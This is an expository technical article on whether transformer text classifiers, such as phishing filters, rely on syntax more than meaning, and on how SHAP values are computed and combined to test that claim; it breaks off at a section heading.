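# Do text classifiers weight syntax ahead of meaning? Testing the claim with SHAP

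## What it would mean for a classifier to put syntax before meaning

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters, sentiment analysers and topic sorters are examples, and many now use a transformer, a neural network that computes a representation of each word from all the words around it. Such a classifier learns from labelled examples, and nobody tells it which properties of a text should count. A phishing filter, which separates fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, may come to depend on what the emails ask for, how their sentences are structured, or a few telltale words.

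To claim that transformer classifiers put syntax before meaning is to claim that their predictions depend more on syntax than on meaning. SHAP, a family of methods that divide a prediction among the parts of the input, can help test this. It estimates Shapley values, which are each part's average marginal contribution to the score. But "syntax", "meaning" and "before" must be defined precisely for SHAP values to count as evidence for or against the claim.

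### From tokens to a score

A phishing filter built on BERT, an early and heavily studied transformer, might receive the line that opens *SoK*, a review of machine-written phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025): "Your Paypall account has been suspended; please verify it within 30 minutes." *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a model turns a line like this into a label. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The model replaces each token with a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The network gets all its information about word order from this second vector. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input.

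The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each one, an operation known as self-attention mixes into every token's vector some information from all the other tokens, to the left and to the right, so that by the last layer the vector at "verify" also reflects "account" and "suspended". A special marker at the start of the text stands for no word at all, and its final vector, h, serves as a summary of the whole email. A small last component, the classifier head, multiplies h by a table of learned weights W with one column per label, and the softmax function turns the results into positive scores that add up to one:

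y = softmax(hW)

With two labels, phishing and honest, W holds 768 × 2 numbers, and y might be 0.97 and 0.03. During fine-tuning, when developers adapt a pretrained model to their task, an algorithm adjusts W, and often some weights in the layers below, until the scores agree with the labels on the training emails. The classifier can learn to use any property of those emails that lowers the error, whether or not it is related to fraud.

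### Form, content and cues

Syntactic form is how a sentence is built: its word order, parts of speech, inflection and the grammatical relations between its words. Semantic content is what the text says, including the meanings of its words and the meaning they make together. A lexical cue is a single word or phrase that predicts a label regardless of its grammatical role. For example, a filter that responds to "urgent" wherever it appears is using a lexical cue and does not use grammar. Lexical cues are easily mistaken for syntax because both seem superficial compared with meaning.

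Grammatical form, meaning and individual words can vary separately. "We suspended your account" and "Your account was suspended by us" report the same event in different grammatical form. "We suspended your account" and "We upgraded your account" have the same form but different meanings. "Verify your account" and "Confirm your account" have the same form and nearly the same meaning, yet a filter that uses "verify" as a cue would score them differently. "Verify your account now" and "Nobody at this bank will ask you to verify an account" share that cue but differ in form and meaning.

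Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, systematically made variants of this kind for language models that answer questions. They measure form by syntactic template, a sequence of part-of-speech tags that many sentences share. Their variants of "Where is Paris located?" include "Whereabouts is Paris situated?", which keeps both template and meaning; "Can you tell me where to find Paris?", which keeps only the meaning; and "Where is Paris undefined?", which keeps only the template. They concede that syntax and semantics are hard to separate completely, and they chose templates because one template can carry many meanings.

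The template measure misses some differences that the wider definition of form includes. "The bank asked the customer for a code" and "The customer asked the bank for a code" have identical templates, although the subject and object have changed places. Anyone reporting that a classifier "relies on syntax" has to say which definition they used.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give the example of "never" in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word is present. To test whether a trained model uses a pattern found in the data, Ravuru and Srivastava remove the pattern with a minimal edit that preserves the relation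 between the two sentences, then check whether the model gives the associated label a lower probability. Of ten patterns, nine passed this test for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a closely related model. The two models were trained on the same examples but learned different shortcuts, so inspecting the training data is not enough to determine what a classifier depends on.

Whether form is a shortcut depends on the task. In CoLA, a benchmark in which the classifier must judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the label is about form, so relying on form is not a shortcut. Phishing detection is less clear. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt with five criteria for spotting fraud, two of which are grammatical errors and unprofessional structure. *Dual-Path Phishing Detection* (2025) lists the ability to pick up grammatical inconsistencies among the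 strengths of language-based filters. Clumsy grammar may well be decent evidence of phishing. But an email is phishing because of the deception it attempts, however good its English, so grammar is a shortcut in this task even when the designers intend the classifier to use it.

### Three senses of "before"

The sense that matters most is decision weight: how much a factor changes the classifier's output. Write s(x) for the phishing score of an email x. Let x_f be the same email with its grammar changed and its meaning kept, and x_c the same email with its meaning changed and its grammar kept. Averaged over many emails, the two effects are

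D_form = mean |s(x) − s(x_f)|

D_content = mean |s(x) − s(x_c)|

The weight claim predicts that D_form is larger than D_content. If D_content is larger, the claim is false for that classifier on those emails. One awkwardness is that no exchange rate exists between amounts of rewording and amounts of changed meaning, and a tester who sets drastic rewrites against timid word swaps can get whichever answer they like. Conflict texts, whose grammar points to one label and whose meaning points to another, get round this in part, because both factors then compete inside a single email. A garbled but harmless note from a colleague is one; a polished request for a password is another. If the label regularly goes with the grammar, the weight claim gains support, and if it goes with the meaning, the claim loses it. (Only in part, because the tester still decides how garbled and how harmless.)

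"Before" can also refer to depth in the network. The layer claim is that, during a single prediction, the classifier computes grammatical information in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. Researchers test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors from each layer to recover a property such as a word's part of speech or its sense. The claim holds if grammatical properties can be recovered from earlier layers than semantic ones, and fails otherwise. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 articles, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) report that probes most often find syntax strongest in the middle layers. They warn that recovering information from a layer does not show that the model uses it.

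The training claim is that a model learns grammar before meaning. Testing it requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. Sensitivity to grammar should reach its final level while sensitivity to meaning is still rising. The claim is wrong if the two rise together or if sensitivity to meaning levels off first. The claim must also specify which stage of training it covers. Earlier reviews that Graichen and colleagues draw on place the learning of syntax early in pretraining, on unlabelled text, but that doesn't establish what happens when a developer fine-tunes the model on labelled emails.

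None of these claims implies another. A filter could learn early in pretraining to identify who did what to whom, do so by its fifth layer, and still score emails only by whether they contain the word "password". Syntax would then come first in the layers and in training but have no weight in the decision.

SHAP applied to the input bears only on the claim about weight. *X-MAP* (2026), a system for analysing the mistakes of spam and phishing detectors, computes a SHAP value for each feature of each message. As is typical of the method, the result is a list of input features with a number beside each, and it contains no information about layers or training steps. Computing SHAP values at a series of checkpoints could show how they change during training, but the ordering in time would then come from the checkpoints.

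The features SHAP can rank also depend on the classifier's inputs. *Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings* (2026) uses grammatical features such as part-of-speech tags. The tag for past-tense verbs has the highest mean absolute SHAP value, 1.66, followed by the tag for base-form verbs at 0.75. This ranking compares grammatical features only with one another. A transformer filter takes in tokens, each of which has both a meaning and a grammatical role, so its SHAP output has no separate values for syntax and meaning to compare.

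### How sentence meaning depends on syntax

Syntax and meaning are hard to separate, with or without SHAP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) sets out the traditional principle that the meaning of a phrase or sentence is determined by what its parts mean and how they are combined. If so, two sentences made of the same words in the same senses can differ in meaning only if they differ in structure, as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" do. If a classifier scores these two sentences differently, the pair alone cannot show whether the score depends on structure or meaning, because both have changed.

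A message in which a bank asks a customer for a code may well be fraud, while one in which the customer asks the bank for a code is routine. A filter that scores the first message higher is working as intended, and it needs syntax to tell the two apart. A classifier can use syntax in this way, to get at meaning, or it can treat a certain construction as a signature of phishing and raise the score whatever the sentence says. Only the second use fits the complaint that a classifier puts syntax before meaning.

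We can separate the two roles by changing a sentence's grammar but not its meaning, for example by making "We suspended your account" passive. If the filter uses grammar only to get at meaning, the two versions should get almost the same score. Their scores may differ slightly because few rewordings are perfectly neutral, and the passive shifts the emphasis from the sender to the account.

Structure can also vary without any visible change in the text. In "big dogs and cats", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "big" may apply only to the dogs or to both animals. The tokens are identical on either reading, so a method that credits individual tokens has no separate item to credit for the difference.

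Insensitivity to word order is easier to interpret than sensitivity. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took examples that BERT-based classifiers had labelled correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five of six two-label tasks, between 75% and 90% of the predictions stayed the same. On CoLA, accuracy fell to 50.7%, about chance, as it should when the task is to detect bad grammar. A classifier that gives the same answer when the words are in random order is unlikely to be relying on syntax or on the meaning of the whole sentence, since shuffling damages both. It is more likely to be relying on individual words. In the sentiment task, which labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, Pham and colleagues found that the polarity of a single salient word predicted the sentence's label at least 60% of the time.

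They also swapped two nouns at random, which usually keeps a sentence grammatical but changes its meaning. The predictions again rarely changed. In the sentiment task, 97.8% stayed the same, as did 85.9% in RTE, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentiment result is weaker evidence that classifiers overlook meaning, because swapping two nouns in a film review seldom turns praise into blame.

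Those classifiers were trained on normally ordered text, and a task may depend on word order more than a particular classifier does. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports that fine-tuning models on shuffled text lowered accuracy only slightly on QQP (are two questions duplicates?) and QNLI (does a passage answer a question?), while CoLA, RTE and the paraphrase set PAWS depended most on word order. Results from one task therefore can't support a general conclusion about transformer classifiers, and some tasks may depend little on either syntax or meaning.

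There is evidence that form can act as a signature, but it comes from models that generate answers, not from classifiers. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned the open language model OLMo-2 on artificial data in which each subject area had its own syntactic template. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly when the prompt used the familiar template, and 93% when the template was the same but antonyms spoiled the meaning. Accuracy fell to 40% when the prompt used a template from another subject area. It fell to 13% when the familiar template was filled with random words, so the template alone was not enough.

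### Why the difference matters for a filter

A phishing filter that puts syntax before meaning will block some harmless emails because their grammar looks suspicious, such as an invoice query from a supplier who writes in a third language and drops the articles. It will also deliver some harmful emails because their grammar looks ordinary. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) gives an example of what the second mistake can look like. Its filter missed a phishing message written as a calm notice about a minor issue with a recent subscription renewal. Both the wording and the grammar are bland, so we cannot tell from this example which of them got the message past the filter.

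Fluent phishing emails are also becoming normal. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed showed signs of AI use, and language models can write scams without the broken grammar that once exposed them. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which rephrasing by a language model substantially lowered the accuracy of traditional detectors, including Gmail's spam filter and Apache SpamAssassin. Rephrasing changes an email's vocabulary and grammar but keeps its intent, so those detectors must have relied to some degree on vocabulary, grammar or both. The experiments don't show which, and the remedies differ. A filter that relies on grammar needs training emails that express the same message in many sentence structures, whereas one that relies on particular words needs the same message in many vocabularies and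 would gain little from more varied sentence structure.

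## Computing SHAP values for a text classifier

A phishing filter gives one score to a whole email. To divide that score among the tokens, SHAP masks many combinations of them, runs the filter on each partly masked email, and calculates how much each token adds to the score on average. The averaging follows a fixed formula, but the scores it uses depend on what the tester puts in place of masked tokens, which output they explain, and how many combinations they can score. Two people can therefore run SHAP correctly on the same filter and email and get different token rankings.

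### The Shapley formula

The formula comes from the theory of cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and must divide it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in "A value for n-person games", the paper that Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* cites for its axioms. Several researchers had already used Shapley values to explain predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as the common measure. Here the players are the tokens of an email and the payoff is the filter's score. The Shapley value of token i is

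φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of tokens in the email, and |F| is the number of tokens. S is a set of tokens that does not include i, and the sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. v(S) is the filter's score when the tokens in S are visible and the others are masked. The last bracket is the change in the score when token i is added to S, which is its marginal contribution. The exclamation marks denote factorials (3! = 3 × 2 × 1), and the fraction is the proportion of all unmasking orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. In a text of three tokens, the empty set has weight 1/3, each of the two single tokens has 1/6, and the pair has 1/3.

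These orders determine only when each word is unmasked. Each word keeps its place in the sentence, so averaging over the orders does not test whether the filter is sensitive to word order.

This formula, the Shapley value, is the only one that satisfies all four axioms listed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989). Efficiency means that the values add up to the whole payoff. Symmetry means that two tokens with the same effect in every combination get the same value. The null player axiom means that a token that never changes the score gets zero. Additivity means that if a score is the sum of two other scores, each token's value is the sum of its values for those two. Neyman proved that the Shapley value is still unique when the axioms are applied only to a single game, the smaller games inside it, and their sums and differences.

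Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from three properties. Local accuracy is efficiency written for a classifier:

s(x) = φ_0 + φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_n

Here s(x) is the score of the full email, n is the number of tokens, and φ_0, the base value, is v(∅), the score with everything masked. Missingness requires a value of zero for any feature absent from the input. Consistency concerns two versions of a model: if a token contributes at least as much in the new version as in the old one, whatever else is visible, its value must not fall. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows how a method can have the first property without the last. Saabas values, an older method for decision trees, always sum to the right total, but they do not average over all orders and so violate consistency. (That paper also calls local accuracy "additivity", which is not what Neyman means by the word.)

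These theorems establish that there is only one acceptable way to divide a given set of scores v(S), but they do not determine the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the choice of v is often the most consequential one in a Shapley-based method, and that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind.

### A calculation with two words

A hypothetical filter gives the text "verify account" a phishing score of 0.90. The score is 0.10 with both words masked, 0.30 with only "verify" visible, and 0.20 with only "account" visible. The words can be unmasked in two orders.

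| Order of unmasking | "verify" adds | "account" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "verify", then "account" | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| "account", then "verify" | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two SHAP values, 0.45 and 0.35, sum to 0.80. This equals the rise from the base value of 0.10 to the filter's score of 0.90, as local accuracy requires.

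Most of that rise comes from the combination. On its own, "verify" raises the score by 0.20 and "account" by 0.10, which would bring it only to 0.40. The remaining 0.50 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain:

0.90 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50

Each word receives half of the 0.50 interaction effect, so the SHAP values are 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 and 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35. The formula splits the effect equally because each word comes second in one of the two orders, so the equal split is not evidence that the filter relies equally on the two words when both are present.

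We also can't tell from the final values how large the interaction was. Suppose another filter scored "verify" alone at 0.55 and "account" alone at 0.45, with the same scores of 0.10 for neither word and 0.90 for both. Its Shapley values would again be 0.45 and 0.35, but its interaction would be zero. The two values also don't show whether either filter would score "account verify" differently.

### Which output to explain

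A classifier usually returns a probability for each label, so that is the obvious output to explain. *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, an official example for the SHAP library, explains the probabilities from a classifier that returns scores such as 0.924 for "positive" and 0.076 for "negative". Probabilities are easy to read, and if the filter blocks everything above 0.5, a reader can see how far each word moved the email's probability towards that threshold.

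Probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. If a filter already gives a probability of 0.97, further evidence can add at most 0.03, so even strong evidence can receive only a small SHAP value. The usual remedy is to explain the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, also an official example, converts the probabilities this way before explaining them. On this scale, the step from 0.97 to 0.99 is about fourteen times as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.52. Log-odds also suit a two-label transformer because they equal the difference between the two numbers that the classifier head passes to softmax, so they are on the scale on which the head adds up evidence.

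Log-odds can mislead in the opposite direction. Raising a probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than raising it from 0.50 to 0.90, although no sensible threshold would treat the two near-certain emails differently. A word may therefore rank first in log-odds but have no practical effect on what the filter blocks.

The choice of scale also affects the size of the interaction. For "verify account", the values in log-odds are 2.47 and 1.93. The ratio between them barely changes, but the interaction falls from 63% of the total to 51%. If the two words' effects had added up in log-odds, the filter would have scored the full text at 0.49, and there would still have been an interaction of 0.09 in probabilities. Anyone interpreting interactions as signs of grammar or combined meaning should check that they appear on both scales.

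Some classifiers return only a label. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a practitioner's post, notes that Shapley values can still be computed for a fixed class, but they are much rougher because they reflect only changes in the top answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the four scores in the example become 0, 0, 0 and 1, so both words get a Shapley value of 0.50 and the difference between them is lost.

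The tester also has to choose which label's score to explain. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, explain the score of whichever label the classifier predicted. This suits a person looking at a single decision, but across a mixed set of emails, a positive value means "towards phishing" in some and "towards honest" in others. Explaining the phishing score every time is safer for comparing emails.

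### What stands in for a masked token

A transformer's input cannot contain gaps, so the tester must decide how to handle each masked token. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the visible features, and suggest simplifying the estimate by treating the features as independent or the model as linear. Treating the model as linear allows the tester to replace each masked feature with its average value. Because words have no average value, unlike numeric features such as income and age, practitioners use several substitutes.

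One way to hide a word is to replace it with a **mask token**, a special token that stands for a hidden word and appears throughout the pretraining of BERT and similar models. According to its documentation, the text masker in the SHAP library uses this token by default, or an ellipsis if the tokeniser has none. Zafar and colleagues use a similar token, the one for words outside the vocabulary. Either replacement tests how the score would change if the word were illegible. The method takes little compute because each combination needs only one run of the filter, and the other words can keep their positions. But the emails on which developers fine-tune a filter contain no mask tokens, so the filter may react to them arbitrarily. The library can also replace a run of masked tokens with a single mask token. With that setting on, later words shift position and the input no longer shows how many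 words are missing.

Developers fill short texts up to a standard length with padding tokens and set the network to ignore them. Using padding as the mask therefore estimates what the score would be if a position contributed nothing, without introducing a foreign symbol that could affect how the network processes the other words. However, padding appeared only at the edge of texts during training, so gaps in the middle are new to the network. It is also a programming error to insert the padding token without switching off attention to it, because the network then processes it like any other token.

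**Deletion.** The tester can delete the word, close the gap and have the filter score the shorter text, which contains only real tokens. But deletion can create a new sentence with a different meaning. Removing "not" from "Do not verify your account" turns a warning into an instruction. In other sentences, deletion joins words that had no grammatical connection. This is a serious drawback for a test of syntax, because the deleted word's SHAP value includes the effect of any new construction its neighbours form.

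**Sampled text.** The tester can fill the gap with other words, score each version and average the scores. The mask token does not offer this: the SHAP documentation notes that its text masker returns a single sample, with no averaging. Where the replacement words come from makes a large difference. Sarpong and Commey separate an interventional value, in which replacements come from a reference distribution regardless of the visible words, from a conditional value, in which they come from texts that contain the visible words:

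v_int(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′) ]

v_cond(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

In these formulas, f is the classifier, E is an average, x_S is the set of visible words, X′ is the set of replacements drawn without regard to the visible words, and X is a random text. The two definitions agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

Interventional and conditional sampling can give very different Shapley values. Suppose a hypothetical filter scores an email 0.90 if it contains "account" and 0.10 if not, and "account" occurs in 20% of all emails but in 70% of those that contain "verify". For an email with both words, interventional sampling gives "verify" a value of zero and "account" 0.64. With conditional sampling, the expected score is 0.26 when neither word is known and 0.66 when only "verify" is known, because "verify" makes "account" likely. The Shapley values are then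 0.20 for "verify" and 0.44 for "account", so "verify" gets almost a third of the credit even though the filter doesn't use it.

Conditional sampling is worth considering because it keeps the masked emails close to real English, and inputs unlike anything in the training data threaten the validity of every kind of masking. However, it can mislead a test of syntax. An article such as "the" predicts that a noun will follow, so "the" could have a substantial conditional value even if the filter ignored articles. A tester might then mistake this regularity of English for the filter's reliance on grammar.

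Replacements can also come from a restricted list. Mindful Modeler describes an example that replaces place names only with other place names, which avoids implausible sentences but changes the interpretation. If a tester replaces "verify" only with other verbs, the email keeps its sequence of parts of speech in every version. The SHAP value for "verify" then reflects the choice of this verb over other verbs, and the base value includes any effect of having a verb in that position. A test with such replacements could therefore find that grammar has little influence even if the filter relies on it.

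The base value depends on the substitute. A row of fifty mask tokens may not get a neutral score, or the same score as a row of ten. If a phishing email scores 0.90 and its fully masked version scores 0.60, the SHAP values of its words sum to only 0.30. A tester should therefore publish the base values beside the attributions.

### Exact values, sampling and Kernel SHAP

An exact calculation needs the score of every subset of the tokens, and n tokens have 2ⁿ subsets. The line about the suspended "Paypall" account has about fifteen tokens, counting punctuation. Fifteen tokens need 32,768 scores, which is feasible for one line. Thirty tokens need more than a billion, and Zafar and colleagues give thirty as an example of a length at which exact calculation is already infeasible. When the text is short enough, exact values contain no sampling error, so any oddity in them comes from the filter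 or the masking.

For longer texts, the simplest approximation is to sample orders. The tester unmasks the tokens one at a time in a random order, records how much each one changes the score, and averages each token's changes over many orders. The changes in any order add up to the full difference, so local accuracy holds regardless of how many orders the tester samples. A correct sum therefore doesn't show that the individual values are accurate. In the two-word example, a single order gives "verify" either 0.20 or 0.70, and at 0.20 "account" wrongly gets the larger value.

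Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the values together by fitting a linear equation to the scores of partly masked texts:

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + … + φ_n z_n

Each z is 1 if the token is visible and 0 if it is masked. The procedure chooses the φ values that minimise the squared differences between g and the filter's actual scores. Ordinary regression would treat all the masked texts alike, and the result would not in general be the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the following weights produce them:

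π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

Here k is the number of visible tokens and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the equation must match the fully masked score and the full score exactly. Otherwise, texts with nearly everything masked or nearly everything visible get the most weight, because they come closest to isolating single tokens. With fifteen tokens, a text with one visible token gets 1,716 times as much weight as a text with seven.

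We can check this on "verify account". The constraints set φ_0 to 0.10 and make the two values sum to 0.80. The two remaining texts, each with one word visible, have equal weight. The filter rises by 0.20 for "verify" alone and by 0.10 for "account" alone, so the procedure minimises

(0.20 − φ_verify)² + (0.10 − φ_account)²

subject to that sum. The answer is 0.45 and 0.35, as before. The fit is poor all the same: the equation predicts 0.55 for "verify" alone, where the filter gives 0.30. The gap of 0.25 is the word's half of the interaction, which a linear equation has nowhere else to put.

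Lundberg and Lee report that Kernel SHAP needs fewer evaluations to reach similar accuracy than sampling separately for each feature. Its values are still estimates when the tester scores only some of the subsets. Zafar and colleagues used 2n + 2,048 combinations per text, following a rule from the SHAP software. For a review of 200 tokens, that is 2,448 combinations out of 2²⁰⁰. They explained each text ten times with the same model and measured how much the top quarter of features overlapped between runs, first using tokens as features and then whole sentences. Across four transformer classifiers and three datasets, the median overlap was between 12 and 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. One likely reason is that a text of eleven sentences has only 2,048 subsets, so the same rule allows enough combinations to cover all of them. A tester who wants results for single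 words should repeat the run with different random seeds and ignore differences smaller than the variation between runs.

### Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP reduces computation by limiting which combinations it scores. It arranges the tokens in a hierarchy by splitting the text into two groups, then splitting each group again until only single tokens remain. The algorithm shares the total between the two largest groups as if they were two players, then shares each group's part between its subgroups. While it divides one group's part, it treats each group outside as wholly visible or wholly masked.

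The phrase "please verify your account" can be split into two groups, "please verify" and "your account". Its four tokens have sixteen subsets, and Partition SHAP scores twelve of them. It skips the four that combine one word from each group, including "verify" and "account" with the other two words masked. If the filter reacts to exactly that pair, the effect appears only in scored subsets that contain at least one complete group.

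According to the SHAP documentation, the algorithm has two advantages. With a balanced hierarchy, the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of tokens rather than exponentially. The algorithm also gives a group of correlated features the same total credit the group would have earned as a single unit. This is useful for phrases such as "within 30 minutes", whose parts mean little separately, but only if the hierarchy groups the right words together. A boundary through the middle of a phrase can change the values of the words on both sides. Testers can supply their own hierarchy, and should report which one they used.

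SHAP's *Exact explainer* describes the results as Owen values, which come from applying the Shapley formula recursively to nested groups. A contributor to the project on GitHub objects that a hierarchy with many levels yields a different quantity, the Winter value. The results match ordinary Shapley values when the model is linear, but otherwise they can differ. A study that compares Partition SHAP with Kernel SHAP is therefore comparing two ways of dividing the score, and some disagreement is to be expected even without sampling error.

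Even quadratic growth soon exceeds the default limit on evaluations, which is 500 in an older version of the source code (GitHub's *_partition.py*). By the rule above, a balanced hierarchy takes 172 evaluations for 16 tokens, 684 for 32, and 43,692 for 256. The algorithm keeps a queue of groups and first divides those with the largest weighted effect on the score. When it reaches the limit, it passes the credit remaining on undivided groups down to their tokens.

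This uses a small budget efficiently if a few phrases decide the score. But the queue orders groups by their total effect. If one word in a group raises the score by 0.30 and another lowers it by 0.30, the group seems to have no effect and goes to the back of the queue. It may never be divided, which leaves two influential words with values near zero. In a long email, apparent differences between neighbouring words may reflect where the algorithm stopped. The simplest check is to raise the limit and see whether the ranking changes.

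Readers of published results often have to guess at these settings. ferret, a toolkit for explaining text classifiers, uses the partition algorithm by default, so researchers can use Partition SHAP without deliberately choosing it. Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, report that words such as "excellent", "captivating" and "boring" contributed to their transformers' classifications of film reviews. They call their SHAP technique "perturbation-based" in one place and "permutation-based" in another, and don't state the replacement token, output scale or number of evaluations. The finding is plausible, but another researcher could not reproduce the values from that description.

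### From subwords to words

SHAP assigns values to tokens, but claims about grammar and meaning are about words, so the token values have to be combined. A tokeniser may cut "Paypall" into two or three pieces, for example, and analysts usually add up the values of the pieces. Since all the token values sum to the change in the score, the word totals do too. Averaging the pieces would break that property, and keeping only the largest value would hide cases where one piece raises the score and another lowers it.

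Alternatively, the tester can treat each word as one feature and mask all its pieces together. Zafar and colleagues, who worked with sentences, call this the direct method and call adding up token values the indirect method. The two methods can give different values. Suppose a filter raises its score by 0.60 only when "verify" and both pieces of "Paypall" are visible. The indirect method gives each of the three tokens 0.20, so "Paypall" gets 0.40 and "verify" gets 0.20. The direct method gives each word 0.30.

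Summing therefore gives extra credit to words that the tokeniser cuts into many pieces whenever those pieces take part in an interaction. Rare words, names and misspellings are the most likely to be cut up, and they are common in phishing emails. A tester might conclude that the filter gives extra weight to spelling errors when the extra credit comes from the tokeniser. Masking whole words avoids this and leaves fewer features to estimate. In the experiments of Zafar and colleagues, sentence values calculated directly were more stable from run to run than token values, while sentence values summed from tokens were often less stable. The main argument for summing is convenience, since one set of token values can be used for words, phrases and sentences without running the filter again.

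### From single emails to a dataset

The weight claim concerns a classifier's behaviour over many emails, so the tester has to combine the SHAP values across emails. A signed average, which keeps the plus and minus signs, shows whether a word generally pushes the score towards phishing or away from it. Random errors tend to cancel as the number of emails grows, but real effects can cancel too. If "not" raises the score by 0.30 in half the emails and lowers it by 0.30 in the other half, its signed average is zero even though it changes the score in every email.

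An absolute average drops the signs first and gives "not" 0.30. It is the better measure of decision weight, which is the size of an effect regardless of direction. The 1.66 for past-tense verbs in the study of temporal orientation is an absolute average, so it does not show which label those verbs favour. The drawback is that errors no longer cancel. If a word has no influence but its estimated value alternates between +0.05 and −0.05, its absolute average stays at 0.05 however many emails the tester adds. The total for many such words can be substantial even though it is all noise.

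When a word is split into pieces, the tester should add the pieces' SHAP values before taking the absolute value. If two pieces have values of +0.20 and −0.15, adding first gives 0.05, which is the word's net effect, while taking absolute values first gives 0.35.

Finally, a word's SHAP values can be averaged over its occurrences or over all emails. Averaging over occurrences shows how strong a word is when it appears, so a rare word like "Paypall" may top the list even if it appears in only three emails. Averaging the word's total per email, with zero for emails that lack it, shows how much it contributes across all emails and favours common words such as "the" and "your". Many of the most common English words are grammatical, so the choice of average alone can move grammar up or down the ranking.

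## Dividing the attribution between grammar and meaning

Each SHAP value belongs to a token that carries both grammar and meaning, no matter how a tester averages the values. Masking "verify" in "verify your account" removes both an imperative verb and the word for checking that something is genuine, so we can't tell how much of its SHAP value came from losing a verb and how much from losing that particular verb.

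The two-word filter from the previous section shows the problem in numbers. It scored "verify account" at 0.90, "verify" alone at 0.30, "account" alone at 0.20 and the fully masked text at 0.10, which left an interaction of 0.50. Now suppose the tester reverses the words, and that a single visible word scores the same in either position. If "account verify" also scores 0.90, the filter needs only the presence of both words, and the joint effect has nothing to do with their order. If "account verify" scores 0.40, the interaction in the reversed text is

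0.40 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0

and the whole joint effect depends on the order. The SHAP values are 0.45 and 0.35 in both cases, because SHAP never scores the reversed text. A filter that spots two words anywhere gets the same explanation as a filter that responds to them only in sequence.

To get further, a tester has to add information about the words, such as their parts of speech, or change what the method removes.

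### Grouping words by part of speech

The easiest tool to add is a part-of-speech tagger. The tester labels every word, then compares the attribution given to function words (such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs) with that given to content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and most adverbs). These two figures may not measure the weight of syntax and the weight of meaning, though they are easily read that way.

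The way SHAP values are summarized can decide the result. Suppose an email has twelve function words with absolute SHAP values of 0.02 each and three content words with 0.10 each. The function words total 0.24 and the content words 0.30, so function words account for 44% of the attribution, or nearly half. But the average function word has only one fifth of the value of the average content word. The total depends on how many words each class has, so an email with more function words could raise their share without any change in the filter. The total also accumulates estimation error. If SHAP values vary by about 0.02 between runs, most of that 44% may be noise. A tester should report the total, the mean and the number of words for each class.

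Treating each class as a single player avoids some of this. The game then has two players and needs only four scores, for the full email, the email with only function words visible, the email with only content words visible, and the fully masked email. Masking the content words in the line about the suspended "Paypall" account leaves roughly "Your … has been …; … it within …", which is close to a bare grammatical frame. The resulting attributions have no sampling error and don't depend on how many words are in each class, although they still depend on the choice of mask.

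Function words only partly overlap with syntax. English also marks grammar through word order, which belongs to no single word, and through endings on content words, such as the "-ed" in "suspended". SHAP therefore attributes some of the effect of syntax to content words. Many function words also carry meaning. "Not" turns an instruction into a warning, and "your" makes a message about the reader. A function word can also be a lexical cue, as "your" might be in phishing emails.

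Grouping by grammatical relation has a similar weakness. A parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, can give each word a label such as subject, object or modifier, and the tester can average the SHAP values under each label. Objects may have the highest average because the objects in phishing emails are so often "account" and "password". A better comparison keeps the word constant. If "account" averages 0.35 both as an object and as a subject, its role seems to make little difference. If it averages 0.35 as an object and 0.10 as a subject, the filter may be responding to the role, but it may also be responding to the different words that surround subjects and objects.

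### Making word order removable

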